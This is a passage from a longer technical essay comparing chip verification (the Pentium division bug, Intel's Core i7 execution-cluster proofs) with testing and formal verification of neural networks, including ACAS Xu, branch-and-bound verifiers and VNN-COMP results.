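The paper gives the improvement as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The results support the first figure, which is the difference in percentage points between 15.89% and 20.45%, but nothing in them yields the second. The three measures together found 29% more errors than random alteration, which is a real benefit. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more in 10,000, which could easily be chance.

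Guidance from all three measures also takes time, about four and a half minutes for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues give no running time for the random method, so it might have caught up if given the extra time to try more texts.

### Why a neuron is not like a branch

These results make sense given where the items on each list come from. An engineer writes a branch in RTL to handle a particular case. If no test has run the line that holds back a request when a queue is full, the engineer knows which test is missing and what the correct result would be.

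Neuron D in the table above has never been active, but a tester can't tell from this what to try next. D might respond to something rare and important, respond to nothing that occurs in practice, or duplicate the work of other neurons. Even if a program finds an input that activates D, the tester still doesn't know what case the input represents, or whether it represents one at all.

Pei and colleagues justified their measure by citing evidence that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, they found that about 84 were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of two different digits shared 46. Activations therefore carry information about the category, but this doesn't mean that each neuron represents one thing. Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that a neuron can't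 always be matched to a specific task.

Even if every neuron detected a meaningful feature, full neuron coverage could leave combinations of features untested. To explain why rare inputs matter, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. The network might mistake a clown for a car because red noses are so rare. But tests can cover both neurons without including a clown, since an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron. Some of the Pentium 4's errata involved the same kind of gap in testing.

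Counting combinations soon becomes impossible, because each further neuron doubles the number of on/off patterns. The four neurons in the table have 16 possible patterns, and the three tests produced three of them, even though coverage at a threshold of 0 was 75%. Chip engineers can't test every combination either, but they know which ones are likely to cause trouble.

### Covering situations instead of neurons

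Testers can also list the conditions to test without looking inside the network. They know what a pedestrian detector is for and where it will be used, even if nobody knows what its neurons do. They can list four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road, which makes 60 combinations, and check that the tests include each one. Adding ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether the pedestrian is carrying something, raises the number to 61,440. A common compromise is to require only that every pair of values from different properties occurs together in some test. Twenty well-chosen tests are enough to do this for weather, light and road type.

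This is much closer to what Intel did, because each item on the list has a meaning and an uncovered item describes a test that somebody can create. The list also stays valid when a company retrains its detector. Neuron 23 may then respond to something different, but "rain at night" still describes the same conditions. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, note that measures based on a network's structure can be burdensome when developers retrain often. They recommend using both kinds of measure because the combination gives more assurance. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found measures for inputs and outputs as well as for internal states. They still list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

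A list of situations to test is less reliable for networks than for chips, because a network may respond differently to two inputs that belong to the same item on the list. In a chip, one rule in the RTL can handle many cases, so a few tests can stand for the rest. The two photographs that made a steering network turn in opposite directions showed the same road and differed only slightly in brightness, so any reasonable list would have put them in the same category.

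A complete list also doesn't show how often the network will fail in use. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares the usual way of building image collections to quota sampling, in which a pollster fills each category with whoever is easiest to reach. It cites a classic case in which statisticians deliberately chose a sample of Italian towns that proved unsatisfactory for the variables they had not controlled. In the same way, a collection with the right number of rainy scenes may contain mostly daytime rain in big cities. A detector that passes 99% of such tests may do much worse on the road. The pass rate is therefore not a reliable guide to the failure rate in use, but the list can still help find situations that nobody has tried.

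For some tasks, people can't easily write down the categories. Requests to a chatbot, for example, have no short list of properties like weather and light. Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a second network learns the categories. It learns to compress each input into a few numbers, and the tester counts which combinations of values have occurred. The researchers report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But these categories are also learned, and a tester who finds an empty one may not know what kind of input would fill it.

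Another approach is to work out what the parts of the network mean. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). They identified the parts of a network that matter most and used them to judge how varied a set of tests is in meaning. However, a tester can know that a part is important without knowing what it represents. If researchers could reliably identify a feature that responds to, say, partly hidden pedestrians, and no test had activated it, the tester would know which pictures to look for. But if the researchers mislabelled a feature, testers would look for the wrong pictures, and any feature the researchers missed would be left out of the coverage measure.

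## How Intel proved part of the Core i7 correct, block by block

Intel turned to formal proof in earnest after selling a processor that sometimes divided incorrectly. The Pentium, released in 1993, divided faster than Intel's earlier chips because it produced two binary digits of the answer per step instead of one. Its method, called SRT, is a form of long division that allows negative digits, so the next digit can correct one that was slightly too high. In decimal, for example, 29 could be written as 3 tens and −1 units.

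The Pentium works in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d, picks a digit q, and calculates

new p = 4(p − qd)

This works as long as p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. To pick q quickly, the chip looks up shortened values of p and d in a table with 2,048 entries. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, 16 entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. Eleven of these had no effect, but the other five could make a division give the wrong answer. When p is at its upper limit, choosing 2 gives a new p of 4(8d/3 − 2d) = 8d/3, which is still allowed. Choosing 0 gives 32d/3, which is four times the limit and too large for the later steps to correct.

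The Pentium bug affected only about one in 9 billion random divisions, but people don't divide random numbers. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million.

Intel's testers noticed the bug in mid-1994, and Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, made it public that autumn. Intel first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy, then gave in and replaced everyone's, at a cost of $475 million. Intel blamed a script for dropping some entries while copying the table, but the pattern of missing entries fits a mathematical mistake better. The chip's fast adder can make p look slightly too small, so the designers had to lower some of the boundaries in the table by 1/8. They apparently also lowered one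 they should have left alone, as Pratt also suspected.

He also pointed out why tests were likely to miss the mistake. Engineers who believe no division can reach an entry won't write a test for it, so even full coverage of everything they consider reachable would not expose the mistake. Pratt had no more faith in hand-checked proofs, which he thought only build false confidence.

Intel had been funding academic research on hardware proof since 1990. According to a timeline in *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), it set up its own research group in early 1995, and by 1998 the group had verified the complete floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro. *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms* (Harrison, 2001) gives the division bug as an example of the errors that led Intel to use proof. For the next few processors, Intel mostly added proofs to its usual tests, but with the Core i7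 it used proofs in place of tests.

### Dropping the coverage tests

Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) describe the project in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*. They worked on the execution cluster, the block that does the calculations for every microinstruction. Microinstructions are the small steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions, and the Core i7 has more than 2,700 kinds. The RTL for a cluster is usually a few hundred thousand lines long.

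The engineers still simulated the cluster early on to catch simple mistakes, and did some harder tests, but they dropped coverage-driven testing. Between five and eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. A conventional testing team for a cluster would have been about the same size or slightly smaller.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why it is hard to replace tests with proofs a little at a time. If engineers prove one feature correct and then stop testing it, they miss any bugs those tests would have found in situations that nobody listed. So they have to keep most of the tests, and the proof saves them little work.

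### Simulating with names instead of numbers

Intel's proofs use symbolic simulation, in which a wire can carry a name as well as a 0 or a 1. Take a circuit with two gates. An AND gate combines inputs a and b, and an OR gate combines the result with input c. An ordinary simulator needs eight runs to try every input. A symbolic simulator needs one, because it computes a formula for the output (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"):

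| a | b | c | AND gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | c | a ∧ b | (a ∧ b) ∨ c |
| X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| X | X | 0 | X | X |

The first row is an ordinary run and the second is a symbolic one. The last two rows use the value X, which means "unknown". If c is 1, the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the AND gate does, so the third row proves that the output is 1 for all four combinations of a and b without computing a formula. In the fourth row, X is too vague to determine the output, and the engineer would have to put the variable names back.

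A simulation that uses X is an abstraction, because it allows for everything the real circuit can do and possibly more. Suppose a wire splits in two, one branch passes through a NOT gate, and both meet at an AND gate. The real output is always 0, since the two branches always differ. But if the wire carries X, both branches carry X and so does the output, because the simulator doesn't track how the branches are related. This lost information can make a proof fail even though the circuit is correct, but it can't let a faulty circuit pass.

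The formulas can become enormous, and for multiplication their size grows exponentially with the number of bits. Engineers therefore use X wherever they can. When checking an addition, for example, they can put X on every wire in a neighbouring multiplier. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) describes how Intel automated this. The program first runs a rough simulation to find the wires that must carry a definite 0 or 1 on each clock tick. It then traces backwards from the result to find what could have influenced it, and sets everything else to X.

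### What Intel proved

For each microinstruction op, and each port p through which it can enter the cluster, the engineers proved

D(p, op) ∧ D_E(p, op) ∧ D_I(p, op) ⟹ wb(p) = spec(op, src(p))

Here src(p) is the input data, wb(p) is the result the cluster writes back, and spec is the function the microinstruction should compute. By the theorem, the result is correct if three sets of conditions hold. D contains the basic conditions, such as which microinstruction has arrived. D_E contains the environment assumptions, which are conditions on the cluster's inputs that its neighbours must guarantee. D_I contains conditions on the cluster's internal state.

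For most microinstructions, one symbolic simulation from inputs to outputs was enough, but floating-point addition needed a case split. The circuit aligns the two numbers before adding them, shifting one of them by a distance that depends on the difference between their exponents. If that distance is unknown, each bit of the result may depend on many input bits. The engineers therefore proved the cases separately to keep each formula small.

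Engineers can confine a run to one case by feeding the wires formulas that produce only permitted values. For example, if two wires must never both be 1, one gets v and the other gets ¬v ∧ m, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". At most one wire is then 1, whatever the values of v and m, and the formulas can still produce all three permitted combinations.

Multiplication and division had to be split into stages. In the kind of multiplier O'Leary describes, the circuit first rewrites the number B as a series of digits b_n, each worth 2^(kn), where k is the number of bits by which successive digits are offset. It then multiplies A by each digit and adds up the products. Symbolic simulation can check each stage, but the overall result also needs some algebra:

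Σ (A × b_n) × 2^(kn) = A × Σ b_n × 2^(kn) = A × B

A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, does this part. O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham, in *Relational STE and Theorem Proving for Formal Verification of Industrial Circuit Designs*, say that one statement of correctness may break into tens or even hundreds of simulation checks. The theorem prover checks that together they imply the original statement. As with the Arm multiplier, this works only if the engineers know which wires carry the digits.

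### An invariant with 800 parts

A symbolic simulation starts with every register unknown, so it also covers states the chip can never reach. The internal conditions D_I exclude the unreachable states that cause trouble. Intel's engineers then had to prove that these conditions always hold, which they did with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Finding an invariant is harder than it sounds. Suppose a circuit has three one-bit registers in a ring, which start as 1, 0, 0, and each passes its value to the next on every tick. An engineer wants to prove that the first two are never both 1. This is true, but it isn't an invariant, because the state 1, 0, 1 satisfies it and becomes 1, 1, 0 one tick later, which doesn't. The circuit never reaches 1, 0, 1, but the condition doesn't rule that state out. The stronger condition "exactly one register contains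 1" is an invariant, because it holds at the start and every tick preserves it.

The invariant for the execution cluster had roughly 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues called finding hardware invariants "something of a black art". They attribute the large number of parts to the Core i7 stopping idle clocks to save power, as the Pentium 4 did. If every clock always ticked, many internal conditions would follow from the assumptions about the inputs. But a register whose clock has stopped may still hold an old value, so the engineers had to prove those conditions separately.

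### Relying on the neighbours

The environment assumptions are one half of a method called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove something about one block by assuming something about another, and then prove the assumption. Suppose a scheduler sends instructions to an execution unit, which takes three ticks to update a certain register. The engineers want every instruction that reads the register to get the latest value. They can prove this in two steps:

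1. Whatever its inputs, the scheduler waits at least three ticks between an instruction that changes the register and one that reads it.
2. If instructions arrive with such gaps, the execution unit always supplies the latest value.

Together, the two proofs establish that the combined system is correct, although neither covers both blocks. If each block has 100 one-bit registers, the combined system has 2^200 possible states, but each proof has to cover only 2^100.

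The method can go wrong when each block relies on the other. Suppose each of two blocks has an alarm wire and raises its alarm whenever the other's is on. An engineer can prove that each block's alarm stays off if the other's does. These proofs don't show that both alarms always stay off, because if both are on, each block is still behaving as designed.

A delay can make such an argument valid. If both alarms are off at tick 0, and each block copies the other's alarm one tick later, then both are off at tick 1, therefore at tick 2, and so on. Invariants work by the same reasoning.

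For the Core i7, Intel's engineers proved the cluster correct under assumptions about the other clusters, but they didn't prove that those clusters met the assumptions. Instead, a program turned each assumption into a checker that reported any violation during the ordinary simulations of the whole chip.

The checkers were needed because a wrong assumption could hide a real bug. When a proof failed, the engineers worked out whether the design had a bug or the failure required inputs that they believed the neighbouring blocks would never send. In the second case, they added an assumption that excluded those inputs. Kaivola and colleagues found the checkers extremely useful and corrected many assumptions because of them. But a checker only tests an assumption in the situations that come up in simulation, and simulations of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second.

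Engineers at Centaur Technology, which designed Intel-compatible processors, based their proofs about microcode on proofs about hardware. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords first proved that the execution units match their specifications, then used those specifications to define what each microinstruction does. For a microcode program that fills an area of memory with zeros, they proved what a single pass through its loop does and extended this to any number of passes by induction. Some other parts of their processor model were not supported by proofs like those for the execution units.

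### When the abstraction is too coarse

If a proof about an abstraction fails, engineers need to know whether the design has a bug or the abstraction leaves out too much detail. A common method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), automates this check. A program tries to prove the property on a very simple model. If it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the real design can behave that way. If so, the design has a bug. Otherwise, the program adds back enough detail to rule out the counterexample and tries again.

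*NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small processor that can add, subtract and combine numbers with AND. To check addition, a program can replace the results of the other two operations with free values, which can be anything. If it also replaced the adder, it would soon find a counterexample in which 2 + 3 makes 9. The real design gives 5, so the counterexample is spurious, and the program would put the adder back.

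In their tool, a language model suggests which logic to replace. An SMT solver then checks that each simplified version still allows every behavior of the original, so a bad suggestion can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

### The bugs that the proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster got into the manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the processor was ready for production. This was the lowest number for any cluster. Two more got past the proofs, but tests of the whole chip caught them before manufacture.

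| Bug | Where Intel found it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster signalled an event incorrectly when it passed negative infinity directly to a store operation | Manufactured chip | The specification didn't say what should happen |
| Two threads updated the same mode setting at once, and both ended up with one thread's value | Manufactured chip | The engineers hadn't done this proof yet |
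| Certain memory accesses caused the wrong type of fault | Manufactured chip | The agreed protocol between two clusters was wrong, and the cluster followed it |
| A flag wrongly reported that a result was inexact | Full-chip simulation | The design and the specification both came from an earlier chip and missed an intended change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | The engineers hadn't done this proof yet |

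Three of the five misses came from incorrect specifications and two from unfinished proofs. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that the method did not fail. That is fair for the mathematics, but using the method also requires writing specifications, and these can be wrong. In the case of the inexact-result flag bug, the design and the specification agreed because they had the same mistake. The engineers thought that automatically comparing their specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

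The comparison with other clusters is encouraging but not conclusive, because the execution cluster mostly does arithmetic, which is unusually easy to specify. Other clusters handle prediction, scheduling and sharing, and they might have had more bugs whatever method Intel used.

### What the engineers had to start with

The team already knew what the cluster was for. They worked on whole clusters because these were the smallest parts with clean, well-documented interfaces. Intel's published two-volume description of its instructions gave them a starting point for the specifications. The hardest specifications to write were for internal microinstructions with little documentation.

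Kaivola and colleagues could also ask the designers, and they valued symbolic simulation and invariants partly because designers could understand both and offer their own insights. The team also had code from earlier proofs and what they called recipes, strategies that had already worked on similar circuits. Where they had no recipe, as with much of the control logic, the work ran late, which accounts for both of the bugs they missed because proofs were unfinished.

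Symbolic simulation of a quantised neural network could work without any of this until the formulas became too large to handle in one piece. When that happens depends partly on how many bits each number has. When Intel added 16-bit floating-point arithmetic to its processors, Kaivola and Bar Kama's team proved every operation correct from inputs to outputs, including multiplication and division, without splitting any of them into stages. For the operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, preparing the proof took a couple of weeks instead of several quarters. The proof work revealed, for example, that the circuit sometimes returned a small negative number when the correct answer was zero. Networks often use numbers with even fewer bits, but a single output can depend on thousands of them.

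### How far such proofs reach now

Intel has formally verified the execution datapaths, the circuits that do the calculations, of all its Core processors since 2005. By 2022 a typical Core processor had over 5,000 kinds of microinstruction. Many of the proofs are based on those for the Pentium 4. Proofs that split a circuit into stages remain a weak point, since even a small change to the design can break them. In *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015), Seger called such proofs "very fragile" and said that designs were growing faster than the capacity of the proof tools.

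Researchers have since verified complete processors, though smaller ones than Intel's. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports a proof that the RTL of a processor with built-in memory protection matches its formal specification. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, Lee and Kang (2026) verified a design with several cores that can each execute instructions out of order.

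They made this manageable by defining a simpler core that executes one instruction at a time. One proof shows that the real core does only what the simpler core allows. Another shows that several simpler cores with a shared memory follow the rules of the instruction set, without having to account for reordering inside a core. AI agents wrote much of both proofs, and a proof checker verified them.

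Language models have also begun to help with invariants. In *CIll* (2026), Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which a model proposes an invariant and a checker tests it. If the proposal fails, the checker returns a state that shows why, such as 1, 0, 1 in the ring of registers, and the model tries again. They report that this approach has helped verify several processor designs, and stress that the guarantee still comes from the checker. In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, 46 problems were still too hard for every program that took part.

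Simulation still has to cover much of what happens between clusters, and between the chip and its software. O'Leary explains that engineers have precise specifications for arithmetic, but only English text, tables and diagrams for most other functions. Intel's theorem about the execution cluster also covers only the results of operations, not how long they take or what traces they leave elsewhere in the chip, so proving it could not have revealed the data leaks that Intel later had to search for.

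## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a network that has a written specification

Intel could prove the execution cluster correct because its engineers could state exactly what each microinstruction should do. Most neural networks have no such specification. A well-known exception is the family of collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Researchers had built the networks as an experimental replacement for part of ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft.

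ACAS Xu chooses between five advisories: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The original design looked up a score for each advisory in a table of situations and picked the advisory with the lowest score. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on many aircraft, so researchers trained networks to reproduce its scores.

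There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at about the same height (nine values). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each network as having five inputs, five outputs, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. That makes about 13,300 weights and biases per network, or about 600,000 in all, which fit into less than 3 megabytes.

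These networks resemble chips more than most neural networks do. Their inputs and outputs are quantities that engineers understand, such as distances and speeds, so people can write down what a network should do without looking inside it. The table can also serve as a reference model, because engineers can compare a network's scores with any entry. But this only tests the network at the distances, angles and speeds in the table, and the network also gives answers for every value in between. The networks also differ from chips in that nobody chose or documented what the 300 neurons do.

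### One property in full

According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also formulated properties for the networks. Property 3 covers an intruder (the other aircraft) that is straight ahead and approaching:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
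| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own | 3.10 radians to π (within 2.4° of exactly opposite) |
| Aircraft's own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score for any input in these ranges. At these speeds, two aircraft at the same height would collide in less than a second.

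Anyone who understands aircraft can judge whether this property is right. But it covers only about one forty-millionth of the space of possible inputs, calculated by taking each range as a fraction of that input's full range and multiplying the fractions. It also rules out only one advisory, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

### Bounds and splits

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties by searching for a counterexample. It writes each neuron's rule as a constraint, then adds the input ranges and the opposite of the desired result. For property 3, the opposite is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Any solution to these constraints is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

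The difficulty is that every ReLU can be on or off. Verifiers rule out most of the combinations by first calculating bounds on the activations. Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a + b

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never above 1.5. The simplest method is to work out an interval for each value in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the claim. To reach it, a and b would both have to be 1, which is impossible because x and −x can't both be positive. The method misses this because the intervals don't record how a and b are related, just as the value X in a chip simulation doesn't record how two wires are related.

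The verifier can now split the problem according to whether a is on:

- If a is on, x lies between 0 and 1. Then b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1.
- If a is off, x lies between −1 and 0. Then a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1.

This proves the claim. If the engineer had claimed that y is never above 0.5, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.8, which anyone can check by running the network.

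Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which rises from 0 to 1 over that range. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel out because each line still shows how the neuron depends on the input.

In larger networks the lines lose precision too, so modern verifiers combine them with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits only the cases the bounds don't settle, and repeats. Many ReLUs never need a split, because the bounds show that they are always on or always off for the inputs being checked. When a network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a verifier can also split the input ranges.

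*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) calls a method incomplete if its proofs are valid but it may fail to prove something true. Computing bounds without splitting is incomplete in this sense. Splitting can remove that limitation for ReLU networks, but the number of cases may become enormous. Researchers are still finding ways to reduce that number, and *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 96% fewer cases on some problems.

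### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues named their verifier Reluplex, after ReLU and simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that may violate some constraints and adjusts the values to fix one violation at a time. Reluplex fixes violated ReLU constraints in a similar way, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated fixes fail.

Their proof that the problem is NP-complete turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose p, q and r are each 0 or 1. Then

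1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if none is. By combining many such formulas, one can build a network that produces a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. So a method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, now uses 100 networks built from puzzles to test whether the verifiers' answers are correct, because the organisers know the right answers in advance. In 2026, four of the 13 verifiers got all 100 right.

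The ACAS Xu properties are another of the competition's benchmarks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network, and three tools settled all of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Ladner and colleagues also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, and it settled 92 of the combinations.

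The successful tools proved 139 of the 186 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of these counterexamples are not faults in the networks, because the competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues meant some of those properties for fewer. For property 3, they left out three networks that handle encounters in which the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching the same height, where "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory. Other counterexamples are real violations, some of which Katz and colleagues had already found.

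### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020) applies counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method used in chip verification, to neural networks. It merges neurons to make a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, so if the smaller network's output stays under a limit, the original's does too.

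Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and the network is

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

To merge h₁ and h₂, a program takes the larger of the two weights for each input and counts the result twice:

h = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
y′ = 2h

The inputs are never negative, so h is at least as large as h₁ and h₂, and y′ is at least as large as y. The maximum of y′ is 6, so y is never above 6.

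Now suppose the engineer wants to prove that y is never above 4. The merged network produces a counterexample, since y′ is 6 when both inputs are 1. For the same inputs, the original network gives y = 1 + 2 = 3, so the counterexample is spurious. The program then splits the merged neuron back into the original neurons and tries the proof again. In a large network, it would split only some of the merged neurons.

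The method must treat neurons differently depending on whether a higher activation raises or lowers the final output. If a neuron does both, the program first splits it into copies that each do only one. Splitting can make the network up to four times as large, so the method saves work only if the program can then merge many neurons without losing too much precision. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz combined the method with an existing verifier, Marabou, and reported that it could then solve more ACAS Xu problems within the time limit.

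An engineer who simplifies a chip can replace a multiplier with the statement that it multiplies. The merging program has no such statement for any neuron, but doesn't need one because it relies only on arithmetic with the weights. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, describes later work on making the results checkable. Their verifier produces one proof that the simplified network is correct and another that the simplification is valid.

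### Contracts between layers

A program can also use assume-guarantee reasoning inside a network by splitting the network between two layers. It first proves that the activations at the split stay within certain limits, then assumes those limits when it checks the remaining layers.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, built a tool called CoVeNN that finds such contracts automatically. They illustrate it with a network that has two neurons at the cut. The tool goes through four steps:

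| Step | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate safe but loose bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Run sample inputs and record the activations | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Guess a contract between the two | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Relax the guess to what the verifier can prove | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

The loose bounds were too wide to prove the property of the later layers, but the final ones were narrow enough.

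Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 problems about seven image-processing networks. It solved 95, while two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, solved 14 and 11 on their own, mainly because they ran out of memory on the deeper networks. CoVeNN holds only one part of a network in memory at a time. It solved 13 of the 20 problems about the deepest network, which had 110 layers and about a million neurons, by cutting the network into three parts. Without the step that tightens the contracts, CoVeNN solved only 45 of the 140 problems.

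*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a similar cut for a different type of hardware, which can hold only a limited number of binary variables.

In both cases the contract is a box, with a separate range for each activation, and this makes the bounds loose. Suppose a program cuts the network with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) just after those two neurons. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the box can't be tighter, but it includes the impossible combination a = 1 and b = 1. A check of the second part therefore can't rule out y = 2. A better contract would add that a + b is at most 1. With thousands of neurons at a cut, there are too many possible relationships to include them all, and no document lists the ones that matter. Each further cut can lose more of these relationships.

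CoVeNN proves each contract before relying on it, whereas engineers only tested Intel's environment assumptions in simulation. Data in these networks also flows in only one direction, so two parts can never depend on each other's assumptions. But engineers can't tell what the layers do from a box of activation ranges, and the box holds only for the inputs in the property being proved.

### What verifiers can handle today

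VNN-COMP 2025 attracted eight teams, one of which withdrew, and had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. These are some of its results:

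| Networks | Parameters per network | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

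The percentages don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical problem, because the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the easy problems. A problem also counts as settled if a tool finds a counterexample instead of proving the property. All 36 results for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and much harder. Transformers multiply activations together, and a product of two uncertain numbers is harder to bound tightly than a ReLU.

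One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proofs may be correct, but the benchmark leaves out images for which a search had found a counterexample, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" could get the same score. Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no equally simple check for a proof. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can verify.

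Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers.

Language models are still far larger than the networks these tools can verify. Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Dolcetti and colleagues note that newer language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The competition's main benchmark on language avoids the problem by verifying only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every list in a box around the lists for the sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, 662 of them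 by finding counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model, which might turn another paraphrase into numbers outside the box.

### Local and global properties

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input should not change the output much. Cordeiro and colleagues write this as

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the chosen input, x is any input within distance ε of it, and δ is the largest change allowed in the output. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, the smallest possible difference in a pixel's brightness in an ordinary image file. A proof for one photograph doesn't apply to another, even one of the same object.

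Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses image classifiers trained in this way. The most accurate classified 85% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for 60%. For networks trained to withstand image changes four times as large, accuracy dropped to about 58%, and the share of images with a proof dropped to about 35%.

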